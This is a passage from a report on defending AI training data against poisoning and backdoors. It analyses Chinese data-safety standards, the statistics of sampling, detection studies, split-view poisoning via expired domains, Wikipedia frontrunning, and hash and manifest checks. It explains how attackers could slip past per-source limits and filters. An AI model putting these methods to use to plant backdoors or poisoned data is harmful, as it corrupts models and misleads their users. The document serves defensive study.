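Sampling twice is worthwhile because a crawler may receive pages that a human visitor never sees. The Poison Fountain campaign runs a service that generates faulty text and code, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how website owners configure their servers to pass crawlers' requests to it. A reviewer who opened such a site in a browser before collection would probably see ordinary pages and approve it. The poison would appear only in the files the crawler collected. Neither sample covers later changes to a page.

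The developer must then filter all its training data for the listed content. An appendix to the standard describes how assessors can test the result. For each type of data, such as text or images, they check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% must pass. They also run keyword searches or classifiers on at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass. The standard doesn't explain the higher figure, but software probably misses some faults that people would notice, which would raise the pass rate. Assessors also read at least 10% of the sampling records to check that the developer tested its sources.

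The standard sets no minimum sample size for the source-by-source test, and small samples make the 5% limit unreliable. Suppose 10% of a site's pages contain listed content. A reviewer who reads 20 pages and rejects the site if more than one is bad will accept it 39% of the time. If the reviewer reads 100 pages and allows up to five bad ones, the figure falls to 6%.

Before the standard came out, TC260, the technical committee that administers it, had already published the percentages in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024).

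| | February 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for each source | 5%, before and after collection | The same, with random sampling as the stated method |
| Check by hand | 4,000 items from the whole corpus, 96% must pass | 4,000 items for each type of data, 96% must pass |
| Check by software | 10% of the whole corpus, 98% must pass | 10% of each type of data, 98% must pass |
| Status of the 4,000-item and 10% checks | Requirements in the main text | Reference methods in an appendix |
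| Backdoors | No requirement | Regular inspection of the model |

A developer with text, images and audio now needs 12,000 manual checks instead of 4,000, but the numbers have moved from the requirements to an appendix of suggested methods. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

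### Listed content and hidden triggers

The sampling rule is designed to catch listed types of content, not hidden triggers. A document can teach a model to write gibberish after a certain phrase without containing anything illegal, hateful or private, so an inspector who applies the list correctly will pass it. Keyword searches won't help much either. The reference method calls for at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, but an attacker has no reason to choose one of them as a trigger.

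The rule does cover some poisoned data. False medical advice, for example, may count as false and harmful information. For medical services, the standard also lists content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge.

The Standardization Administration of China covers backdoors separately, in its requirements for trained models. Developers must regularly inspect the model for backdoors and fix any they find, for example by further fine-tuning or by machine unlearning (training a model to lose something it has learned). Assessors then review the developer's methods and its records of using them. The standard doesn't specify a test or a pass mark, so a developer could comply with a weak test. Still, a company elsewhere that borrowed only the sampling numbers would leave out the requirement on hidden triggers.

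### The chance of catching at least one poisoned item

Suppose a corpus contains k poisoned items and inspectors examine a random fraction f of all items. Any particular poisoned item has a probability f of being in the sample. If it is there, an inspector recognises it with probability r. The chance of catching that item is therefore f times r, and the chance of missing it is 1 − fr. An attack goes entirely unnoticed only if inspectors miss all k items, which has a probability of about (1 − fr)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore approximately

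1 − (1 − fr)^k

The formula treats the poisoned items as independent. This is accurate enough for drawing the sample when poison is rare. It is less safe for recognizing poison, because an attacker may write all the items in the same way, and an inspector who is fooled by one may be fooled by all.

When fr is small, the chance of catching at least one poisoned item depends almost entirely on kfr, the number of poisoned items that inspectors can expect to recognise. That number has to be about 3 for the chance to reach 95%.

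Suppose 250 of the developer's 155 million documents are poisoned, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' simple backdoor. A sample of 4,000 documents, or 0.0026% of the corpus, would contain a poisoned document only about 0.6% of the time, so even inspectors who recognized every poisoned document they read would almost always miss the attack. To have a 95% chance of finding one, they would have to read about 1.2% of the corpus, or 1.85 million documents. At one minute per document, that would take one person about 17 years of full-time work.

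Software can examine far more documents than people can. A 10% sample would contain 15.5 million documents, about 25 of them poisoned. But if the software recognises only 1% of the poisoned documents it examines, it has a 22% chance of recognising at least one.

| What inspectors examine | Poisoned items included, on average | Chance of catching at least one if r = 100% | If r = 10% | If r = 1% |
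|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 documents from the corpus | 0.006 | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| 1.85 million documents | 3 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 15.5 million documents (10%) | 25 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 22% |
| All 155 million documents | 250 | 100% | Over 99.9% | 92% |
| 4,000 of the 50,000 purchased examples | 20 | Over 99.9% | 87% | 18% |

The last row assumes that 250 of the purchased examples are poisoned. The sample is the same size as in the first row, but it covers 8% of the set and would contain about 20 poisoned examples, or about seven if only 90 were poisoned. So sampling is a realistic defence for fine-tuning data, provided inspectors can recognise poisoned examples. The developer could even have every purchased example read, which at a minute each would take about 830 hours. That is a lot of work, but affordable for a company that trains large models.

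A random sample of 4,000 documents is useful for estimating how common a fault is. The estimate's precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. If 4% of documents have a listed fault, the sample will usually give a figure between 3.4% and 4.6%, whether the corpus contains a million documents or a billion. That is precise enough to compare with a limit of a few percent, but the sample is of little use for measuring rare items. Even if inspectors recognize every poisoned document they see, and find none in the sample, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 116,000 of its 155 million documents are poisoned.

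### How many failures the rule tolerates

A larger sample does not help if the developer is allowed to ignore the poisoned items in it. Under a 96% pass rate, a sample of 4,000 passes with 160 failures. If a developer applied that pass rate to poisoning and all 160 failures were poisoned documents, the corpus would probably contain about 6.2 million more, roughly 25,000 times as many as the simple backdoor needed. The 98% pass rate has the same problem. It allows 310,000 failures in a 10% sample of the corpus, so even if software recognised all 25 poisoned documents in the sample, they would barely affect the result.

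An attacker can exploit the same weakness in the limit for each source by spreading the poison across many sources. Suppose the attacker gets one bad page into each of 250 sites with 1,000 pages each. Then 0.1% of each site's pages are bad, a fiftieth of the limit. Even if reviewers read every page and recognised every poisoned one, the rule would still require them to approve all 250 sites.

The purchased examples would pass too. If inspectors recognised all 20 poisoned examples in their sample of 4,000, the pass rate would be 99.5%.

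A percentage limit makes sense for harms that grow with the share of bad data, which is probably true of much of the content on the Chinese list. It works less well for backdoors, which have mostly depended more on the number of poisoned items than on their share. A 5% limit would allow 50 poisoned items in a source of 1,000 and five million in a source of 100 million.

The Standardization Administration of China sets a much stricter limit for examples that people label or write to teach a model a task. Someone must check a sample from each batch by hand, and a single piece of illegal or unhealthy content invalidates the whole batch. A developer could reject a batch for suspected poison in the same way, but only if its inspectors rarely mistake clean items for poisoned ones.

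### Whether inspectors recognise poison

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested professional inspectors on images. They made 16 sets of 1,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different method for each. They recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies. Three people checked each set, and nobody checked more than one.

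The inspectors found 91.7% of the poisoned pictures when only the label was wrong, and about 89% when the label was wrong and the picture was altered. They found less than 14% when the attacker had altered the picture slightly and left a correct label. Random guessing would have found about 10%. The inspectors flagged 9.1% of the clean pictures as poisoned, so at that rate a completely clean source would fail a 5% limit.

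Because one picture in ten was poisoned, the inspectors saw something suspicious every few minutes. People looking for one document in 620,000 would probably be less alert. The study also used a single collection of tiny images, so the exact rates don't carry over to text. It is plausible, though, that people checking text would also notice wrong answers and overlook small changes in otherwise correct items.

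Zeng and colleagues also used five automated methods to pick the 1,000 images most likely to be clean. Many of the results were worse than picking at random. Against one attack, every image that one method picked for the attacked category was poisoned. The group's own method picked subsets with no poisoned images. But it finds a small clean subset for use in other defences, so a developer who needs the whole dataset would still have to decide what to do with the rest.

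Automated checks can catch crude poison in text. *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of pretraining poison, did not disguise the planted text and reports that a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned item as low quality. Draganov and colleagues tried two checks on a known attack that inserts an odd trigger word into examples. A language model acting as judge caught every poisoned example, and so did a simple comparison of word frequencies with those in a normal dataset.

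Both checks then failed on the group's own examples, the short answers with a hidden preference. A judge that did not know about the attack caught at most 1.2% of them. A judge that knew the target and the method caught between 1.4% and 5.8%, depending on the target. The word-frequency comparison caught 4% to 5%. The checks flagged clean examples roughly as often as poisoned ones, so a flag did not help the developer tell them apart. The formula above would overstate the value of such a check, because it counts every flag on a poisoned item as a success. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

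Other attacks on fine-tuning data have also been hard to detect. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones to make the model reveal other contributors' data. The best filtering method they tried had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flags that were correct, and a perfect filter scores 1. Most of the poisoned examples went undetected. A sample of 4,000 would have contained almost 80 poisoned examples, so the only difficulty was recognising them.

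*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested an older idea that poisoned examples stand out during training because a model learns them slowly and makes larger errors on them. Removing the half of the data with the largest errors removed 48% of the poison, about as much as removing half the data at random would have. *PoisonForge* (2026) uses no explicit triggers and about ten poisoned examples in a thousand. It describes them as indistinguishable from normal examples, but this is a claim about their design, not a result from testing whether inspectors could detect them.

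Inspectors have something more definite to look for when the poison is faulty code or false statements. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain's service in August 2026, and three members of the team checked 322 of them for four kinds of fault: calls to functions that don't exist, misuse of functions that do, false factual claims, and broken logic. The checkers found at least one fault in 68% of the documents. Their agreement was 0.92, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The majority opinion served as the correct answer, so high agreement doesn't prove that they found every fault.

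Six language models given the same instructions agreed much less with the human verdicts, scoring between 0.16 and 0.57. A developer who needs to check millions of documents therefore can't replace careful readers with a language model and expect the same results.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the material through the filters that developers use to clean public training data. The filters for StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of the poisoned code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The share of checked code documents that were faulty fell from 66.5% before filtering to 65.2% afterwards. The filters check the form of code, such as whether its syntax is valid, but not whether it does what it should.

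Text filters varied far more. One set kept 50.8% of the poisoned text and another only 0.1%. However, most removals came from a rule based on how many words contain a letter, which removed genuine technical documentation even more often. On its own, a classifier from one set of filters rated 42.6% of the poisoned text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. A developer who sent the lowest-rated pages to human reviewers would therefore steer them away from this kind of poison.

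These tests used public filters, and the large AI companies may have better ones. The group also did not train a model on the material, so its effect on a model is unknown. They ran three published attacks through the same tests to see whether the filters would remove poison known to work. The poisoned items passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for their clean counterparts.

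False alarms limit what any of these methods can do on a large corpus. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls the auditing of training data "significantly underdeveloped" and warns that filters with good detection rates in controlled tests become impractical at scale because they discard too much good data. In the developer's 10% sample, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents would produce about 155,000 false alarms. The flagged documents would include at most 25 poisoned ones, which reviewers might not recognise.

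### Designing a better sample

Sampling works well against crude or concentrated poison and against careless suppliers. If a site sends every crawler to Poison Fountain, about two-thirds of the collected documents will have a fault that a careful reader can find, so a sample of 20 will almost certainly expose the poison. A vendor whose workers paste in nonsense or copy the wrong answers will fail just as quickly. If 30% of a delivery is visibly bad, a reviewer who reads 20 items and allows one failure will accept the delivery less than 1% of the time. These problems are probably more common than skilled attacks.

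The developer should stratify the sample, drawing separately from each source or group of sources, to get more from the same amount of reading. A single random sample of the whole corpus comes mostly from the largest source. At the share that Graf and colleagues report for Wikipedia, a random sample of 4,000 will include about three encyclopedia articles. That is too few to judge the encyclopedia by, even though the developer may repeat its text several times in training. Reading a few hundred articles, including extra ones edited shortly before the snapshot, would be a better use of the reviewers' time.

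Stratifying also reveals poison concentrated in one place. Suppose fifty workers each wrote 1,000 of the purchased examples, and one of them wrote all 250 poisoned ones. Reviewers read 80 examples from each worker, 4,000 in total. If they recognise every poisoned example they read, they will find about 20, which is 0.5% of the whole sample but 25% of that worker's examples in it, five times the Chinese limit for a source. If they recognise only one in ten, they will find about two. That would still pass a 5% limit, but two confirmed cases from one person are a good reason to read the rest of that person's work.

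Comparing results across sources can catch an attacker who spreads poisoned pages across many sites. In the example of 250 sites with one bad page each, a sample of 100 pages per site would include about 25 of the bad pages. A reviewer looking at a single site would see at most one failure and would not be concerned, but someone who compared all the failures might notice that they share a phrase or promote the same product.

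The developer should also examine unusual items more often than ordinary ones. These include recently changed pages, posts from new accounts, text that appears on several unrelated sites, and phrases that are rare in the rest of the corpus. Software can count phrases in every document, so f is 100% for this check. Many backdoors need a trigger that seldom occurs in clean text. Each poisoned document may look normal on its own, but 250 documents containing the same rare phrase may look odd together. The word-frequency check by Draganov and colleagues worked this way on the attack with an odd trigger word, and it flagged no clean examples. Counting phrases will not find poison that lacks a distinctive phrase. A web corpus also contains an enormous number of harmless rare phrases, such as product codes and surnames, so reviewers will need to be selective.

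Reviewers should test code by running it and checking the results. Checking only whether imported libraries exist would not have exposed Poison Fountain, because Zhang and colleagues found fewer missing imports in its code (3%) than in genuine code (10%).

A sample weighted towards suspicious items can't be used directly to estimate how common a fault is, because it would overstate the rate. The developer should therefore also keep a purely random sample.

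Measuring r is also worthwhile, because it is otherwise a guess. The developer can add known poisoned items to the reviewers' queue without telling them, count how many they report, and remove all of these items before training. Using several kinds of poison would show which ones the reviewers miss. The measured rate would apply only to those kinds, but it would still show if the reviewers were catching almost nothing.

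A second reviewer should check each flagged item, because most flags on a large corpus will be false alarms. The developer should investigate every confirmed hit, whatever the pass rate. Staff can then search the source, the author's other work and the rest of the corpus for similar items, and keep the source out of training until they have finished. One confirmed hit in a random sample of 4,000 suggests that the corpus contains many more poisoned documents, with about 39,000 as the simplest estimate. If it contained only 250, fewer than one such sample in 150 would include any of them.

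## Checking that the data received are the data that were vetted

Data can change after a developer vets a sample and before training begins. A web page may change, a supplier may send a revised file, or someone may alter a stored copy. Integrity checks are meant to catch such changes.

The gap between vetting and download matters most when different organisations do the two jobs. For many image datasets, the maker publishes an index, a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users fetch the pictures from the original websites. Split-view poisoning exploits the fact that users get whatever those addresses hold on the day they download, however carefully the maker filtered the pictures.

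Dataset makers publish indexes because copies are expensive to store and may raise privacy or copyright problems. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) processed 122 million documents from German academic websites but released only an index, because European law on sharing such collections is unsettled. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) could host its pictures directly because its makers understood them to be in the public domain. Its users all download the same files from one place.

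A developer that downloads pages, vets its own copy and trains on that copy avoids this problem, provided nobody alters the copy. But if it relies on someone else's captions, quality scores or safety filtering, it needs to know that its files are the same ones that person examined.

### Expired domains in image datasets

An attacker can gain control of a web address in a published dataset by buying its domain after the owner stops paying for it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of ten image datasets an attacker could have taken over this way.

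They looked up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres, and counted it as expired only if all four lookups found no record. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a registrar, a company that sells domain names, offered it for sale. They left out domains held by speculators, which are often slow and expensive to buy. Then they calculated how many images an attacker could control for $1,000, buying the domains with the most images per dollar first.

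The result was between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each dataset. Their revised table, which covers 13 datasets in 2023, gives minimum figures from 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets were usually more exposed. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a 2010 set of celebrity faces, but 0.29% of those in LAION-2B-en, a 2022 collection of captioned images.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought a year's control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two other collections of captioned images, for $60. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

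The attack works only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for images. They answered each request with an error message so that nobody received altered data. After excluding ordinary web crawlers, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, still had at least 29 downloads a month.

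Carlini and colleagues also tested whether so few images could affect a model. Someone who buys a domain can change a picture but not its caption in the index. In their own copy of LAION-400M, the researchers therefore chose 1,000 pictures whose captions already mentioned a certain object, such as an apple, and replaced them all with the same unrelated picture. They did this for ten objects, then trained an image-recognition model on the altered dataset. For six of the ten, the model mistook the unrelated picture for the object in the captions. Each attack altered 0.00025% of the dataset. Removing duplicate pictures would probably have stopped this simple version of the attack.

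The researchers then looked for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original files, only one domain hosting more than ten images met both conditions. It belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

They found no such domain in LAION-400M, although about 183 million of its images, or 45%, had changed by August 2022. They inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious. The search could have missed a small attack, because 4.2 million domains hosted at least one changed image.

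### What has changed since 2022

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem and suggested publishing a SHA-256 cryptographic hash for every image. The maintainers of six datasets adopted the suggestion: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that sent about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

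Users still have to turn that check on. The hashes for LAION-400M are optional too. The researchers say this is because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large datasets released after the paper first appeared, had no hashes.

Publishing hashes also achieves little if download programs don't check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, another face dataset, already had hashes before the study. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found that only one script per dataset could check the hashes.

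The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack reveals no new weakness because it works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked this protection.

More recent measurements show that links in published datasets still decay quickly. *LEMoN* (2024), a study of wrongly labelled data, reports that only 9.96 million (78%) of 12.8 million images from DataComp, another index of captioned images, could be downloaded in November 2024. It also reports that some captions were wrong because the picture had changed after indexing.

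*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a larger crawl of DataComp, which had tried 372 million addresses by April 2026. The crawl retrieved a file from 76.1% of them, while 2.9%, or 10.9 million addresses, failed because the crawler found no record of the domain name. Carlini and colleagues had earlier found that the share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.09% to 1.51% across datasets released since 2021, but their count is not directly comparable because it required four failed lookups.

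The DataComp figure also does not show how many of the missing domains were for sale. Some may have failed only temporarily. But a domain that an attacker had already bought would respond normally, so it would not appear among the failures.

### Malicious edits just before a snapshot

Frontrunning poisoning depends on timing, because editors often undo vandalism on an encyclopedia within minutes. If a page is copied into a dataset before editors correct it, the bad edit can remain in the dataset after it is gone from the site.

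| Time | Event | Live article | Copy in the 1 June snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June, 00:00 | The program starts copying the encyclopedia | Clean | None yet |
| 1 June, 13:40 | An attacker edits the article | Poisoned | None yet |
| 1 June, 14:05 | The program reaches the article | Poisoned | Poisoned |
| 1 June, 14:50 | A volunteer undoes the edit | Clean | Poisoned |
| 20 June | The program makes the next snapshot | Clean | Still poisoned |

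A developer who looks up the article on 2 June will find nothing wrong with it. Comparing the downloaded snapshot with the publisher's hash will not reveal a problem either, because the snapshot is genuine.

English Wikipedia produced a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month when Carlini and colleagues studied it in 2022. The snapshot program copied articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, at a similar pace each time, so the researchers could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. In 18 months of edits, they found that about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. They made no edits themselves, but estimated from these figures that at least 6.5% of malicious edits could get into a snapshot.

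The researchers assumed that Wikipedia would neither block the attacker nor limit the rate of editing, although they expect that it would do both. They also chose the best timing with hindsight. The estimate is cautious in other respects, because they allowed one attempt per article and counted doubtful timing as failure. The reversal times come from edits whose comments contained words such as "revert", so they cover only bad edits that someone noticed, and a subtle falsehood might last much longer.

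At a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot. Moderators would probably notice that many edits, but an attacker who wanted to spread a falsehood about one company might need only a few.

Of the 35 non-English Wikipedia editions in the study, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Datasets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, so a poisoned article makes up a larger share of the text.

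Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the way Wikipedia makes snapshots. One is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker could not know when to edit. Bad edits lasted 2.5 hours on average, about a tenth of that period, so the researchers estimate that random ordering would protect about 90% of articles. The protection would be weaker against an attacker who kept restoring the edit from new accounts.

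Their other proposal is to hold the snapshot for a day before releasing it and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. By their figures, moderators undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would cut the share of bad edits that survive from 50% to 10%. The program that applies the corrections should ignore changes by anyone else, or an attacker could use it to delete good text. Neither proposal would help much with neglected articles, where a bad edit may survive for weeks.

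Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. A developer can protect itself without waiting for Wikipedia to act. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so the developer can take the newest version of each article that had stood unchanged for at least a day before the snapshot, although some facts will then be slightly out of date. The developer should require a longer period for articles that few people edit.

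Ordinary web pages rarely have a public edit history, but the developer can collect the same page several times and keep only text that appears more than once. This removes short-lived changes but not poison from a site's owner, who can leave it in place indefinitely. It can also discard a lot of good text. In the 26 half-yearly crawls that Idahl and colleagues processed, only 32% of distinct web-page texts appeared in more than one crawl, compared with 58% of PDF texts. Collecting pages a few weeks apart would probably lose less.

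### Comparing hashes

The developer calculates a hash of each file when reviewers approve it and stores the hash with the file's address and the date. When the file arrives again or enters a training run, software checks it against that hash. Any file that does not match goes into quarantine, a separate store that the training software cannot read. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for the developer's 155 million documents would fill about 5 gigabytes, far less than the text itself.

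The developer should hash the original files, not only the text extracted from them. Idahl and colleagues identified documents by a hash of their extracted text, and in August 2026 they tried to recover a sample from the live web. They could still download 40% of the PDFs, and 56% of those files were identical to the archived ones. But when they extracted the text again, only 36% of the identical files produced the same text, because their text-recognition software did not give the same output every time. A check on the extracted text alone would have rejected almost two-thirds of the unchanged files.

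Even with original files, a strict check rejects harmless changes, because comparing hashes shows whether a file changed but not how much. Suppose a dataset includes a photograph of a lighthouse, 1,200 pixels wide, and the site's owner later redesigns the page and shrinks the picture to 600 pixels. It still shows the same lighthouse, but the file contains different bytes and has a different hash, so the software rejects it. The software would report the same mismatch if a new owner had replaced the lighthouse with a dog.

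Harmless changes to files are common. Carlini and colleagues compared their 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M with a fresh download from 2023. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A developer who rejected every image with a changed hash would have lost 1.8 million, or 62%, of the images still available, even though the researchers had found no attack on the dataset.

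The developer may be able to keep some of the quarantined files. It can check each one for the two signs that Carlini and colleagues used in their search: changed content and a new domain owner. If both are present, staff should reject the file or examine it closely. If the content has changed but the owner is the same, the change is more likely to be harmless, though a hacker may have broken into the site. A file that passes this examination needs a new hash and a new vetting date.

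### Accepting near-duplicates

A looser check accepts files that closely resemble the originals. For pictures, developers can use a perceptual hash, a fingerprint designed to change only slightly when the picture's appearance does. One simple kind shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 bits. The resized lighthouse might differ from the original in two bits and the dog in thirty. A developer who allowed up to five differing bits would keep the lighthouse and reject the dog.

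An attacker can adjust a harmful picture until its perceptual hash matches that of the vetted one. Carlini and colleagues cite several studies of such attacks and conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent split-view poisoning. The perceptual hashes supplied with COYO-700M can help recognize a picture after a harmless change, but they would not stop a determined attacker.

| What happened to the picture | Exact hash | Perceptual hash |
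|---|---|---|
| It stayed the same after vetting | Accepts | Accepts |
| The site's owner resized it | Rejects | Usually accepts |
| A new owner put up an unrelated picture | Rejects | Usually rejects |
| An attacker put up a picture designed to match | Rejects | May accept |
| An attacker poisoned it before vetting | Accepts | Accepts |

Near-duplicate checks for text often compare short sequences of words. Idahl and colleagues took every five-word sequence in the old and new versions of a document and calculated the share that appeared in both. After weighting the results to represent the whole collection, they found that about 9% of web pages and 25% of PDFs were still available and had a share of at least 80%, compared with 5% and 8% that yielded exactly the same text.

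A limit of 0.8 would be far too loose to defend against poisoning. An attacker could insert a block of about 240 words into a 1,000-word page with no repeated phrases and still pass. The planted comments in the simulation by Graf and colleagues averaged only 37.5 words. For text, it is safer to find exactly which words have changed and treat them as new material. Software can do this if the developer keeps the vetted text as well as its hash.

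Near-duplicate matching is therefore better for sorting the files in quarantine than for deciding which ones to admit. Staff could start with the files that look least like the originals. They would still need to check some of the close matches, since an attacker who knows the rule will try to make poisoned files that closely resemble the originals.

### Signed manifests and media credentials

A signed manifest also helps the developer confirm that the hashes themselves are genuine. The supplier lists every file with its size and hash, adds the dataset's version and date, and signs the list with a private key that it keeps elsewhere. The developer checks the signature with the supplier's public key, which it should have obtained separately, for instance when signing the contract, and then recalculates each file's hash. Because the signature covers the whole list, the developer can also detect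 missing or additional files.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key approved the manifest, which may be out of date. An attacker who cannot forge a signature might resend last year's genuine manifest along with files the supplier has since withdrawn, so the developer should check that the manifest's version number is current.

Of the developer's sources, the licensed archive and the vendor of instruction examples can both sign their deliveries. Nobody can do the same for the crawl as a whole, because no single party wrote or approved its pages. Common Crawl could sign its archive files, and a developer could then confirm that it has the same archive as everyone else, but the signature would not show whether the websites in it are honest.

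Media credentials are signed records attached to individual pictures, videos or sound recordings. The best-known system, Content Credentials, comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera, editing program or image generator that supports it can record how a file was made, add a hash of the content and sign the record. If someone later crops the picture with a supporting program, the program can add a signed entry about the crop. A developer that trusts the signer of that entry could then accept some of the harmless changes that a plain hash check would reject.

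Most pictures on the web have no signed provenance record, and many websites remove these records from uploaded files. A missing record is therefore poor evidence of tampering. A valid record does not show that a picture is harmless either, because an attacker can sign pictures too.

Credentials would not have stopped the apple attack by Carlini and colleagues. The harm came from pairing a picture with the wrong captions, and the picture could have been a genuine photograph with a valid credential. A manifest for captioned images therefore has to tie the address, the caption and the picture together. One release of LAION-5B came with hashes of the addresses and captions but not of the pictures, so a new domain owner could have swapped a picture without changing any of the hashes.

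### Poison that predates the hash

LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that the dataset's makers removed 2,236 links after comparing it with hashes of known illegal material, and released a cleaned version. If the original index had included a hash for every picture, the illegal ones would still have passed the check, because it only detects pictures that have changed since they were indexed.

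Hash checks also fail to catch propaganda that was already in the data when the hashes were computed. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 English-language items from the Pravda network, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). These items are a tiny share of the archive's billions of pages, but each will match its hash for as long as the archive exists.

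The date on which someone first calculated the hashes therefore matters. If a maker spends a year collecting addresses and then downloads everything again to create the hashes, it will record as approved any new content on domains that an attacker bought during that year. The maker should calculate each hash from the file it vetted. Someone who adds hashes to an old dataset needs an original copy. Carlini and colleagues published backup hashes only for datasets where they had original or nearly original files.

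The hash list needs protection from insiders. Besides separating duties and keeping audit logs, the developer can hash the entire list and give that hash to an outside party, so that even a senior administrator could not alter an entry unnoticed.

The defences that Carlini and colleagues propose rely on dataset maintainers being honest. A dishonest or hacked maintainer could send one customer a different list from the one everyone else receives, with hashes that match the poisoned files. To expose this, the researchers suggest public logs of addresses, captions and hashes, similar to the logs that browsers use to detect fraudulent website certificates. Users could compare the list they received with the public one.

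## Buying data and labels, and using generated examples

A valid signature on the 50,000 purchased examples doesn't show who wrote the answers, whether a chatbot wrote some of them, or whether anyone at the vendor read them. Inspecting the files won't settle these questions either, so the developer has to get the information from the vendor, preferably before signing the contract.

### What a buyer can demand

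In GB/T 45654-2025, the Chinese standard with the 5% sampling rule, TC260 also requires developers to have a legally valid contract for commercial data. The developer may not use the data unless the supplier can give both commitments about its source, quality and safety and material to support them. The developer must also review the data, the commitments and the supporting material.

The rule puts the burden of proof on the seller but doesn't define supporting material, so a signed letter might be enough. An honest vendor can also make a sincere commitment about a subcontractor's work that it never saw. A buyer worried about poisoning needs more specific terms.

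| Contract term | What the developer can do with it | How poison could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of origin for each batch | Compare the vendor's account with the data | The vendor repeats what a subcontractor told it |
| Named subcontractors, with approval of any change | Vet the companies that do the work | An approved subcontractor passes work to someone else |
| A worker number on every example | Sample each worker separately, and find the rest of a suspect's work | Two people share an account, or one person has several |
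| Disclosure of AI tools | Treat generated answers as generated data | A worker secretly pastes in a chatbot's answers |
| Right to audit | Check logs and interview staff | The auditors see only what the logs recorded |
| Prompt notice of incidents | Stop training before the data are used | The vendor hasn't noticed the incident |

The vendor can keep the list of workers' names and give the developer only a number for each worker, as long as that number stays the same from batch to batch.

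An audit right does little good if the developer never uses it. One inexpensive test is to pick 20 delivered examples at random and ask the vendor for the log entries for each within a day. A vendor that keeps proper logs can do this easily, but one that has to reconstruct them will probably be late or leave gaps.

### Recording where purchased data came from

The Standardization Administration of China's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652-2025) sets out the records a developer must keep. For data from a website, the developer records the address. For data from another organisation or person, it records the dataset's name and the organisation it came from, and keeps the contract or licence. Assessors check the developer's review of the supplier's commitments. They also draw at least 1,000 items for each type of source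 and check that the attached information gives their origin.

For the purchased examples, those records would identify the vendor but not the subcontractor or worker. After an attack, they would help the developer remove the whole purchase, since the developer couldn't use them to find only the work of the person responsible.

The same standard requires several sources for each type of data, such as text in one language, and each source must supply at least 1% of that type. This prevents a developer from relying on a single supplier, but it sets a minimum for each supplier's share, whereas a defence against backdoors needs a maximum. One percent of 50,000 examples is 500, several times the number that implanted the simplest backdoors in fine-tuning experiments. Read literally, the rule would also limit a developer to 100 sources for each type, so a whole web crawl would presumably have to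 count as one source.

The Standardization Administration of China's data standard covers poisoning meant to cause either general damage or targeted errors. But it only recommends that developers look for poisoned data and repair or remove them, and assessors treat this as optional. A developer can therefore pass the assessment without checking its data for poison, although GB/T 45654-2025 separately requires it to inspect the model for backdoors.

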